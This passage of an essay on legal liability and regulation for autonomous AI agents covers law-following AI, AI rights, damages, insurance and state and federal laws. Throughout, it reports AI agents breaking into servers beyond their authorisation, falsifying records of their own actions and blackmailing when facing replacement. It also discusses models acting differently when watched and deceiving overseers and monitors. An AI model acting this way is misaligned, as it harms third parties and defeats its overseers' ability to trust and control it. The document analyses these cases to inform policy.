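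AI agents, unlike animals, can read statutes and reason about them. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose that the law impose duties on the agents directly and, at least in high-stakes settings such as government, require companies to design them to obey. A law-following agent would refuse an illegal order from its user and would not use illegal means to carry out a legal one. They call such an agent a "legal actor", meaning that the law attributes actions and duties to it without giving it any rights. They compare it to a knife, which nobody blames for a stabbing. If a knife could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it and could retract its blade, they argue, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

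Many legal duties depend on what someone knew or intended. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest practical substitutes for AI systems, such as treating a model as knowing any information it received during the task, and using its written reasoning as evidence. Under this approach, the Hugging Face agent that wrote that it was authorized to access only the target server would have knowingly broken the law. That alone would not mean OpenAI knew any more than it did, but OpenAI would have had its own duty to ensure that its agents followed the law.

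A misaligned system may disregard this aim as it disregards others. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that agents will not follow the law by default and that making them do so reliably may be difficult. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law only while it believes someone is watching. She cites Anthropic's 2025 experiments with 16 leading models in simulated companies. Every major model did something harmful, such as blackmail, in at least some runs where it faced replacement or a conflict between its goal and the company's. Explicit instructions not to do so reduced this behavior but did not eliminate it.

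She also cites more encouraging results from a test in which eight models received 322 prompts inviting them to help violate the laws of war. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts. But the requests were openly illegal, so the refusals show that models can recognize illegality. Failing to recognize it was not the problem at Hugging Face, where agents often wrote that their actions were out of bounds and continued.

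Obedience to the law is also hard to define. An agent that follows the letter of the law may find a loophole. To follow its spirit, the agent has to understand what the law is for, and Hernandez Delgado argues that this brings back the problem of teaching it human values. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records the discussions of more than forty scholars without presenting them as a consensus.

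The proposal would help most with misuse, because a model that reliably obeys its developer could refuse a user's illegal order. For misaligned behavior, it gives developers a clearer goal than "good values" but no new method for achieving it.

### Legal personhood and rights

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. The idea met strong opposition from robotics and legal experts, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems have no legal personality.

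Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law recognizes human beings as persons because of what they are, whereas it makes corporations persons to organize dealings among people. The Parliament's suggestion was closer to the corporate kind, since it was meant to settle who pays and did not depend on robots having feelings or dignity.

The main objection to giving AI systems rights or legal personhood is that it could obscure the responsibility of the people who build and use them. Air Canada argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If AI systems were legal persons, a company could win with that argument. It could also register its agent as a person with a small bank account, and a victim with a large claim might have no one else to sue.

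O'Keefe and colleagues answer a similar objection by saying that duties for AI agents would add to the duties of developers and users. This answer works for their own proposal, because an agent without rights owns nothing and a victim would have to sue a human or a company anyway. It would work for legal personhood only if lawmakers kept the developer liable alongside the electronic person, and then the victim would gain little from the extra defendant.

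Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose rights for a different reason, which is to make violent conflict between humans and AI less likely. They are concerned with future systems that match or exceed human abilities and have their own goals, and they would let such systems make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. In their model, which uses illustrative figures, humans and an AI can each attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it.

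| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side gets more by attacking, whether the other side attacks (1,000 rather than 0) or stays peaceful (5,000 rather than 3,000). Both therefore attack and get 1,000, though each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Enforceable contracts would let the two sides trade, for instance computing power for a cancer treatment, and an attack would destroy all the later gains from trade. If peace with trade were worth more than 5,000 to each side, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. But with the other figures unchanged, each side would still attack if it expected the other to, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

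The argument depends heavily on the payoffs, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, and on humans having something to sell that would further the AI's goals. It has little bearing on the accounting agent, whose only goal was to finish a report.

### What could a court take away?

A bookkeeper caught using a stolen password could be fined or imprisoned, and would also lose a job and a reputation. The accounting agent has no money, freedom, job or reputation to lose, and its work on the report would be over before a court heard the case.

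Hernandez Delgado suggests giving AI agents something to lose. Spanish law recognizes entities without legal personality, such as investment funds, which hold separate assets and can be fined in their own name. An AI agent could similarly have a fund of money or prepaid computing time from which victims could collect, and a regulator could revoke its license to use computers. But the developer or its customers would have to provide the money. The fund would help victims, as a deposit against damage does, but the agent would lose nothing it cared about unless its goals depended on the money or the computing time.

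Shutting down the agent seems more severe, but it has little effect if thousands of identical copies keep running. Retraining may prevent the next break-in, as repairing a brake may prevent the next crash. The developer can do either at any time, without a trial or a finding that the agent broke the law.

An agent with long-term goals might well want to avoid being shut down. Salib and Goldstein argue that threats would still not deter it, because a misaligned system already expects its owner to shut it down or retrain it if it is discovered. A further penalty cannot make its prospects worse, and the threat might give it another reason to hide what it has done. They would therefore start by granting the system rights, which would give it something to lose.

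Hernandez Delgado describes a draft proposal by Weil that would offer an AI rewards without making it a legal person. Trusted people would sign contracts on the AI's behalf, collect the agreed benefit if the AI performed well, and promise to pass it on in whatever form the AI requested. The AI could not enforce that promise in court, so the reward would influence it only if it expected those people to keep their word.

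## Whether the threat of paying damages changes what AI systems do

Because a court can take nothing from the accounting agent itself, damages can prevent the next break-in only by way of its developer, through a chain of three steps:

1. The developer expects to pay if its agents harm people.
2. To pay less, it changes how it trains, tests or deploys them.
3. The agents then do less harm.

### From the developer's bill to the agent's behavior

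A developer responds to the damages it expects to pay, which may be far less than the harm its agents do. In the earlier example, monitoring software cost 10 cents a job and prevented 48 cents of loss, so a developer that paid for every break-in would install it. But to collect damages, a victim has to find out whose agent broke in, find a legal claim that covers the loss, and win. Hugging Face could not at first find out whose agent had broken in. If only one victim in ten collects, the software saves the developer about 5 cents a job in damages, which is less than the 10 cents it costs, so leaving it out is cheaper.

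Lawsuits are also slow. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and four months later no court was known to have ruled on it. Weil answers that companies act on the liability they expect, so a late award matters little if they know the rules in advance. He therefore wants legislatures to set the rules early instead of leaving them to judges. Bad publicity arrives sooner than a judgment, and Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational harm from a lawsuit deters companies more than the damages do.

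The threat of damages does not deter the agent itself, however large the sum. The agents in OpenAI's test did respond to the prospect of disqualification, but that threat concerned their own scores, while OpenAI's legal costs did not affect whether they passed.

A developer could try to make the threat of damages influence a model's behavior by penalizing, during training, any action that might lead to a lawsuit. But the developer can penalize only the misconduct it detects, so the model might learn to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it.

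### What a company can change

A developer that wants to pay less in damages may not know how to remove the behavior that makes it liable. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to look for better methods, as Weil argues, but the developer may not find any in time.

A developer who does not understand why the agent took the password can still limit the damage by restricting what the agent can access, restricting who can use it, or not deploying it.

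Character Technologies did something similar. In October 2025, while Megan Garcia's lawsuit and others were pending, it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This restricted minors' use of the chatbots but did not necessarily change what the chatbots said to adults. Regulators and members of Congress were also pressing the company, so the lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change.

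Leading developers can also delay their own models. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no specific incident prompted the training delay. These decisions are weak evidence that liability makes companies hold back, although Anthropic had warned investors two months earlier about claims over its agents, and fear of those claims may have played a part.

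### Harm larger than the company

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes the incentives of companies that are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the damages a court might award. Once the damages exceed everything a company owns, further harm costs it nothing, so it has no financial reason to prevent that further harm.

Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Without precautions, the risk is 2%. The table shows what each of the three safety regimes open to the developer would cost under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

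| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Damages the company expects to pay | Harm to expect | Total for company | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 4,000 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 50 | 2,000 | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 25 | 1,000 | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 5 | 200 | 205 | 400 |

Moving from the basic regime to the advanced one costs the company another $40 million. It saves the company only $25 million, half a percent of its $5 billion, but it reduces expected harm to society by $1 billion. The company therefore stops at the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is by far the best for society.

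A company with more than $8 billion to lose would adopt the advanced regime, and with more than $37.5 billion to lose it would adopt the comprehensive one, even though it still could not pay for the whole catastrophe. Ortutay reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares in November. On these figures, strict liability would give a company with that much to lose enough reason to be careful.

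The threat of damages would fail again if the possible harm were larger. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a company worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Either amount of damage would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to give up the extra profit.

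### Why negligence may do better

Under negligence law, a careful company owes no damages, so one more precaution can save it from paying any. Suppose a jury would certainly hold the $5 billion company liable with only the basic regime, and certainly would not with the advanced one. The basic regime would still cost the company $60 million in total, but the advanced regime would now cost only $50 million, so the company would adopt the advanced regime, which it would not do under strict liability.

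Ramakrishnan adds that negligence law would give a company's lawyers more influence. They could tell its leaders that thorough testing and good safeguards might save the company from bankruptcy. Under strict liability, the lawyers could not make that argument, and he expects decisions to fall to businesspeople and programmers who may be less sensitive to the risks.

His own figures contradict his further claim that negligence law would give this company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime. The company expects to pay only $100 million even if it takes no precautions, so it would not spend $200 million to avoid liability under any rule. Hand's formula would require the comprehensive regime, because moving to it from the advanced regime costs $150 million and prevents $800 million in expected harm. But if courts required it, the company would save money by keeping the basic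 regime and accepting that a jury would find it negligent.

The advantage of negligence over strict liability also depends on how often careful companies escape liability. If liability is certain under the basic regime, the advanced one is worth its cost only if it gives the company more than a 60% chance of escaping liability. Ramakrishnan expects that his behavioral malfunction doctrine would leave developers only a small chance of doing so. That could be enough when a precaution is only slightly too expensive to be worthwhile under strict liability. For example, if the advanced regime cost $36 million instead of $50 million, a 5% chance would make it worthwhile.

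These calculations assume that a company decides only by comparing expected costs. Its managers may fear bankruptcy more than the calculations imply, because they would also lose their jobs and reputations, or less, if they are convinced that their model is safe.

### Tests that become evidence

A developer can't choose sensibly among precautions without knowing how dangerous its model is. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from finding out.

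Suppose the accounting agent's developer is deciding whether to test how often the agent uses stolen passwords. If the test reveals a problem, the developer can try to fix it and later tell a jury that it was diligent. But the supplier's lawyer could use the same test to prove that the agent was capable of the break-in and that the developer knew it. Proof of knowledge could also expose the developer to punitive damages. A developer that never ran the test can say it didn't know, though a jury may decide it should have known.

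Makers of toxic substances have long had similar reasons not to study their products' dangers too closely. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse in AI, because regulators can require makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods to test their products or disclose hazards, while AI developers face much less of this pressure. Investigating after an incident is also risky, because American courts generally keep later repairs out of evidence, but many do not extend this protection to the investigation that led to the repairs.

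Ramakrishnan considers strict liability a partial solution at best. A victim would no longer need to show what the developer knew, but evidence of wrongdoing would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. The developer would also still have a reason to avoid creating evidence that its model caused the harm.

Strict liability could even encourage developers to release models in a more dangerous way, by publishing them for anyone to download. A victim may then be unable to prove which model was involved, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own computers may have logs showing what the model did. Ramakrishnan's example is a cyberattack by a malicious user, but the victim of a misaligned copy would have the same difficulty. Developers benefit from being hard to trace under both strict liability and negligence, but negligence gives them a reason to hesitate before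 publishing a model, because a jury might find that doing so was careless.

Developers' conduct in 2026 only partly confirms this fear. OpenAI and Anthropic published long and often unflattering accounts of their agents' break-ins, although California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI has withheld details of other incidents. If the published admissions help plaintiffs win, other developers' lawyers will probably advise them to publish less, except where reporting rules require disclosure.

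### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil agrees that ordinary damages cannot deter harm too large for anyone to pay for, and argues in *Tort Law as a Tool* that most of the expected harm from AI is of this kind. He proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when their systems cause a smaller harm that suggests one could have happened.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug and cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human overseers and from another AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Split among the hundred participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive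 damages on top of the $100,000.

This could solve the problem of the $5 billion company. If every deployment led to such a lawsuit, the company would owe punitive damages of $2 billion under the basic regime, $1 billion under the advanced one and $200 million under the comprehensive one. The comprehensive regime would then be its cheapest choice. But many risky deployments would never lead to a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, the awards would have to be ten times larger to have the same effect. The award under the basic regime would then be $20 billion, which the company could not pay either.

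American law is also an obstacle, as Weil acknowledges. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, which victims of a misaligned system could seldom prove. Weil would drop that requirement, which he says state courts or legislatures could do. The size of the award is harder to defend. In his example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation, but the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. In 2007 it added that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit, which would exclude most victims of a catastrophe.

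The jury would also have to estimate the risk of something that never happened. A risk of 0.02% would reduce the punitive damages to $200 million, and a risk of 2% would raise them to $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That may make the jury's estimate better than one a regulator made before the failure, but it would still be a guess that could change the damages by billions of dollars.

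Companies might also respond by suppressing the warning signs and leaving the danger in place. Weil himself notes that the most cost-effective ways to prevent small harms may not reduce the risk of a catastrophe as much. For example, the developer of the clinical trial system could train it never to coerce patients. The lawsuits would stop, but the system might still be willing to deceive its overseers when more was at stake, and they would have less reason to suspect it.

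Weil sees no strong reason to expect this, or to expect a catastrophe without smaller harms first. The break-ins of 2026 support his second point, because they did little damage compared with a catastrophe and gave plenty of warning. There is more reason for concern about the first than he allows, because models increasingly recognize tests and behave differently in them. A developer could honestly believe it had removed a dangerous tendency when it had removed only the visible signs.

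Punitive damages also require a successful claim for ordinary damages. Hugging Face has not sued, and negligence law would cover little of what it lost, so the best-documented warning so far might have led to no punitive damages.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil also proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy its model unless it found an affordable policy or persuaded investors to put up enough money to cover the risk. Developers would pay for risk through their premiums from the first day. They would also have to persuade an insurer that their models were safe, which could restrain a developer too confident to worry about lawsuits.

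Insurance covering only part of the catastrophe would be enough to change the $5 billion company's choice. Suppose the company had to buy $33 billion of coverage, about a sixth of the possible harm, at a premium equal to the insurer's expected loss. The premium would be $330 million with the basic regime, $165 million with the advanced one and $33 million with the comprehensive one. Adding the cost of each regime and the risk to the company's own $5 billion gives totals of $390 million, $240 million and $238 million, so the comprehensive regime would be the cheapest by $2 million.

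This works only if the insurer can tell which regime the company has adopted. Otherwise the insurer must charge the same premium for all three, and the company saves money by choosing the cheapest. Compulsory insurance could then make matters worse, because the company would have transferred much of its risk to an insurer that could not check what the company was doing.

Weil rejects the American nuclear liability system as a model for AI. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to buy insurance up to a limit and caps their liability beyond that limit. He thinks this is a reasonable way to compensate victims when regulators know how to make a technology safe. For AI, a cap would remove the developer's incentive to prevent the largest disasters, the ones Weil most wants to deter.

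### Insurers' AI exclusions

Weil's proposal needs insurers that are willing to cover AI, but many have been moving to exclude it. Business policies traditionally had no terms specific to AI, so an insurer might have had to pay for an AI agent's mistakes without having priced that risk. In 2025, the American insurer W.R. Berkley drafted a broad exclusion for claims involving AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

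Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that by November AI exclusions were spreading through both general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes, and that most businesses had not checked their coverage. In September, Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, had described a divided market in which most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. If a policy does not mention AI, the parties may disagree about whether its general wording covers an agent's break-in. If it excludes AI, they may disagree about whether AI caused the loss. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions.

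If an insurance exclusion meant the accounting firm had to pay the supplier itself, the firm would have a stronger reason to restrict its agent. But a small firm might go bankrupt and leave the supplier with nothing, and its insurer would have less reason to ask how it supervised the agent.

Insurers may be leaving partly because they cannot tell careful companies from careless ones. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest in this claim because her company, DLTASKOP, plans to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risks. If she is right, insurers cannot rely on their usual security checklists to decide who should pay a lower premium.

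Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers' retreat from covering AI could slow its adoption. Weil would welcome some slowing if premiums reflected the danger of each use. But an insurer that excludes all AI discourages safe uses as much as dangerous ones and does not reward companies for being careful.

### What Anthropic told investors

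In September 2026, Anthropic warned prospective investors that customers and users might bring claims over rogue agents. Its prospectus lists misalignment, errors and security issues among the problems that could do more harm as agents become more autonomous, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026).

Anthropic told investors that the liability limits in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims about autonomous agents, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Anthropic also said it is legally unsettled whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, and when they legally bind whoever deployed the agent. A contract with a customer would not normally limit what a third party, such as a supplier, could claim.

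A week before these reports, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own. He suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them, but also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for something unforeseen. With that question open, the accounting firm and its agent's developer can't be sure which of them would pay, and each may leave a precaution to the other.

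In a filing of October 26, Anthropic warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, and disclosed that its insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

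American companies have to disclose their main risks when they sell shares, and their lawyers tend to list anything that might later upset an investor. Anthropic's warnings are good evidence that it expects some claims over its agents' behavior, but much weaker evidence that this expectation has changed how it trains or deploys those agents.

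## Duties that apply before any harm

If a fire in a restaurant's kitchen spreads to the shop next door, the shop's owner can sue the restaurant. Most cities also inspect restaurant kitchens before any fire, because compensation comes too late for anyone who dies and the restaurant may be unable to pay it. Lawmakers can likewise impose duties on AI developers before their systems harm anyone.

### When rules work better than lawsuits

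Four factors largely determine whether liability or regulation works better, as Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which a law journal published the following year:

1. whether companies or regulators know more about the risk
2. whether companies could pay for the harm they might do
3. whether they might escape a lawsuit
4. how much each system costs to run

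Shavell suggested that societies broadly get the choice between liability and regulation right. They leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and regulate serious hazards to health and the environment.

Developers know far more than any regulator about how they trained their models and what their tests found, which is a reason to rely on liability. But even they cannot predict when an agent will overstep, and the threat of lawsuits can discourage them from investigating. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because society relies on developers to discover these risks. Although he defends negligence law, he concludes that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse". He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers investigate and reduce the risks.

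The next two factors favor regulation of the largest developers. A catastrophe could cost more than a developer owns, and many victims will never sue. Some will not know whose agent harmed them, as Hugging Face did not at first, and others will have no claim because they lost only money.

The cost of enforcing the rules depends on who they cover. Inspections cost money every year, even if nothing goes wrong, unlike courts, which cost money only when somebody sues. Inspecting every accounting firm that uses an AI agent would be wasteful, since any harm most of them caused would be modest and they could pay for it. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so inspecting them would cost little compared with the harm they might do.

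### Why the two can work together

Lawmakers don't have to choose one or the other. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), a company spends x on safety, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best choice for society makes x + p(x) × h as small as possible. But if victims sue with probability q and the company owns y, the company minimizes

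x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

It therefore spends too little if some victims don't sue or if the harm exceeds what it owns. Neither problem matters under regulation, because the company must meet the standard before it can operate. But the regulator cannot observe each company's h, so it has to set one standard for all of them.

Suppose a developer that spends x million dollars a year on safety has a 1 in x chance of an accident that year. An accident at one developer would cost strangers $100 million, and an accident at another would cost them $4.9 billion. The regulator knows that the average is $2.5 billion but not which developer is which. Both developers could pay damages in full, but only a quarter of accidents lead to a lawsuit.

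| In $ millions a year | Safer developer spends | More dangerous developer spends | Spending plus expected harm, both developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 10 | 70 | 160 |
| Liability alone | 5 | 35 | 200 |
| One standard of 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Standard of 10, plus liability | 10 | 35 | 195 |

Liability alone makes both developers spend too little, while the single standard makes the safer one spend five times as much as it should. Combining the two works slightly better than using either alone. The regulator can set a low standard that suits the safer developer, because the threat of lawsuits makes the other spend more than the standard requires.

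Now suppose that neither developer owns more than $1.6 billion. Under liability alone, the more dangerous one spends only $20 million, and the total cost rises to $290 million. The regulator then does best to return to the $50 million standard, and adding liability does not improve the result. A developer whose model could cause a catastrophe is closer to this second case.

Shavell also considers dangers that the regulator understands better than the companies do. If companies underestimate a danger, they will take too little care under liability alone, and a regulatory standard can correct this. An agency could have such an advantage in AI if every developer had to report incidents to it, because each developer otherwise learns mainly from its own incidents.

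### Two laws about what models do

California and New York have passed laws of this kind. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) created the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since January 2026. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

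- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- engage in "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human"
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user"

Helping to make a weapon is usually misuse. The other two descriptions can fit misaligned behavior, and neither mentions what any person intended.

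The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would not cover an equally dangerous model trained with less computing, so a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the definition. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must address the risk that a model circumvents oversight while the company uses it internally. These developers must also send summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months.

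Every developer of a covered model must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most types of reportable incident involve actual harm, but a developer must also report a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

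The act also protects employees who manage these risks and report a serious danger. Large developers must let them report anonymously within the company and must tell directors about these reports at least once a quarter. These rules could help when staff know something that leaders don't, as happened at OpenAI on June 27, but a quarterly report would have been too slow to stop an attack that began two weeks later.

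New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same frameworks as California, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

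New York is stricter in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and a repeated violation can cost a large developer $3 million. To develop, deploy or operate a covered model in the state, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to a license that depends on the model's safety.

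Neither law would help the supplier in the accounting case, because $80,000 is far below the threshold. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the rule on deception could require a report. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions, and the test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, not its safety controls, or that the episode did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

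### Do these laws presuppose a human failing?

The presupposition argument is weak against these two laws. A developer must report a model that deceives it, even if the developer was careful. The developer pays a penalty only for its own wrongdoing, such as concealing the incident or ignoring its own framework. The laws define those wrongs in advance, so nobody has to find one afterwards to explain what the model did.

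These duties avoid the argument partly because they don't determine who should pay for the harm. A developer that follows its framework and promptly reports its model's escape owes nothing under either law, even if the model hurts many people. New York's law gives victims no right to sue over violations. It also lets a developer argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. A developer might argue that the model's autonomy is such a factor, which California's ban on the autonomy defense is meant to prevent.

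The definition also covers only foreseeable risks, so a developer could argue that it excludes misbehavior new to the whole field. Because each developer writes its own framework, it can write a vague one that is easy to follow.

### The dispute in Washington

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks liability is the best guarantee of safety. He told Congress in September 2026 that creators should be "liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also argues that existing liability laws work better than new rules.

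Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent accused AI companies of warning about extinction while asking the government for a "liability shield". Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face and said the labs "can slow down any time they want to". He has a point about shields, because a company whose model passed a government test could blame the government when the model did harm. But extinction is a poor example for his case, since nobody would be left to collect damages. His view also assumes that courts would make developers pay for smaller harms, which Weil doubts. Weil warned that existing law may leave nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it, as Stanciuc also reports.

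The White House has combined this preference for lawsuits with voluntary promises. On September 29, AI executives signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The plan may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards, as Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

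At a hearing on September 30, Republican senator Josh Hawley called for a law making developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The law would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy had introduced their bill by the next day, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

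Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so a developer that was merely careless might escape liability. Stanciuc, however, says the bill applies to developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which sounds more like negligence. Under either description, a victim gets nothing from a developer that took every sensible precaution.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the hearing that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices could already support some civil cases. He warned that hacking laws may be harder to use because they require proof of intent, which lawmakers defined with humans in mind. He shares much of Bessent's confidence in liability, but he urged Congress to go further and make developers strictly liable. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the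 CLAIM Act (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), which would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI models, recommended that Congress require evaluators to work inside AI companies while the companies develop models and use them internally. He also wanted companies to preserve their agents' written reasoning. A check just before release would have come too late for the Hugging Face attack, which mostly involved a model OpenAI never meant to release. Apollo could gain business from a requirement for embedded evaluators, but they would reduce the regulator's main disadvantage, which is knowing less than the developer.

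Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would go further still. It would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The senators were also considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

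A power to block releases can apply even when no one was careless, since a careful company can still build a dangerous model. But it might not cover models that a company only uses internally. The draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including the reporting duties in California and New York.

The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September, and none of these federal proposals had become law by early December. Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which would let the government block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). California uses the same thresholds.

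### Protection for companies that report

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one online. The department processed none of the applications (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

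Anthropic reported the episode to the government itself. Nobody was hurt, so a lawsuit would probably never have revealed it. The report is useful to other developers because their agents may also turn to a real system when a practice one fails.

The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate delay or "a failure to take responsibility". The task force then put a defense official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process. In mid-October, three federal agencies published voluntary advice on preparing for and responding to incidents. A House bill from June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

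A developer may hesitate to report an incident if the report could lead to a penalty. In November, the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent sells app-building software and is not a news organization, so its account needs some caution. If the account is right, the administration has partly softened its position since Bessent ruled out a liability shield. Regulatory liability normally means penalties from government agencies, so victims could still sue.

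American regulators have offered pilots a similar bargain since the 1970s. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential NASA program can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. A comparable rule for AI could protect a developer that reported the visa applications but not one that knowingly let its agents continue.

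Protection from victims' lawsuits would be much harder to justify. It would encourage reporting by making victims bear the loss, and it would weaken developers' reason to prevent incidents. A narrower option is to keep the report confidential. California and New York already exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymized summaries. Confidentiality should make developers more willing to report, but a victim may never learn from the report whose agent did the damage.

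### The case against rules made in advance

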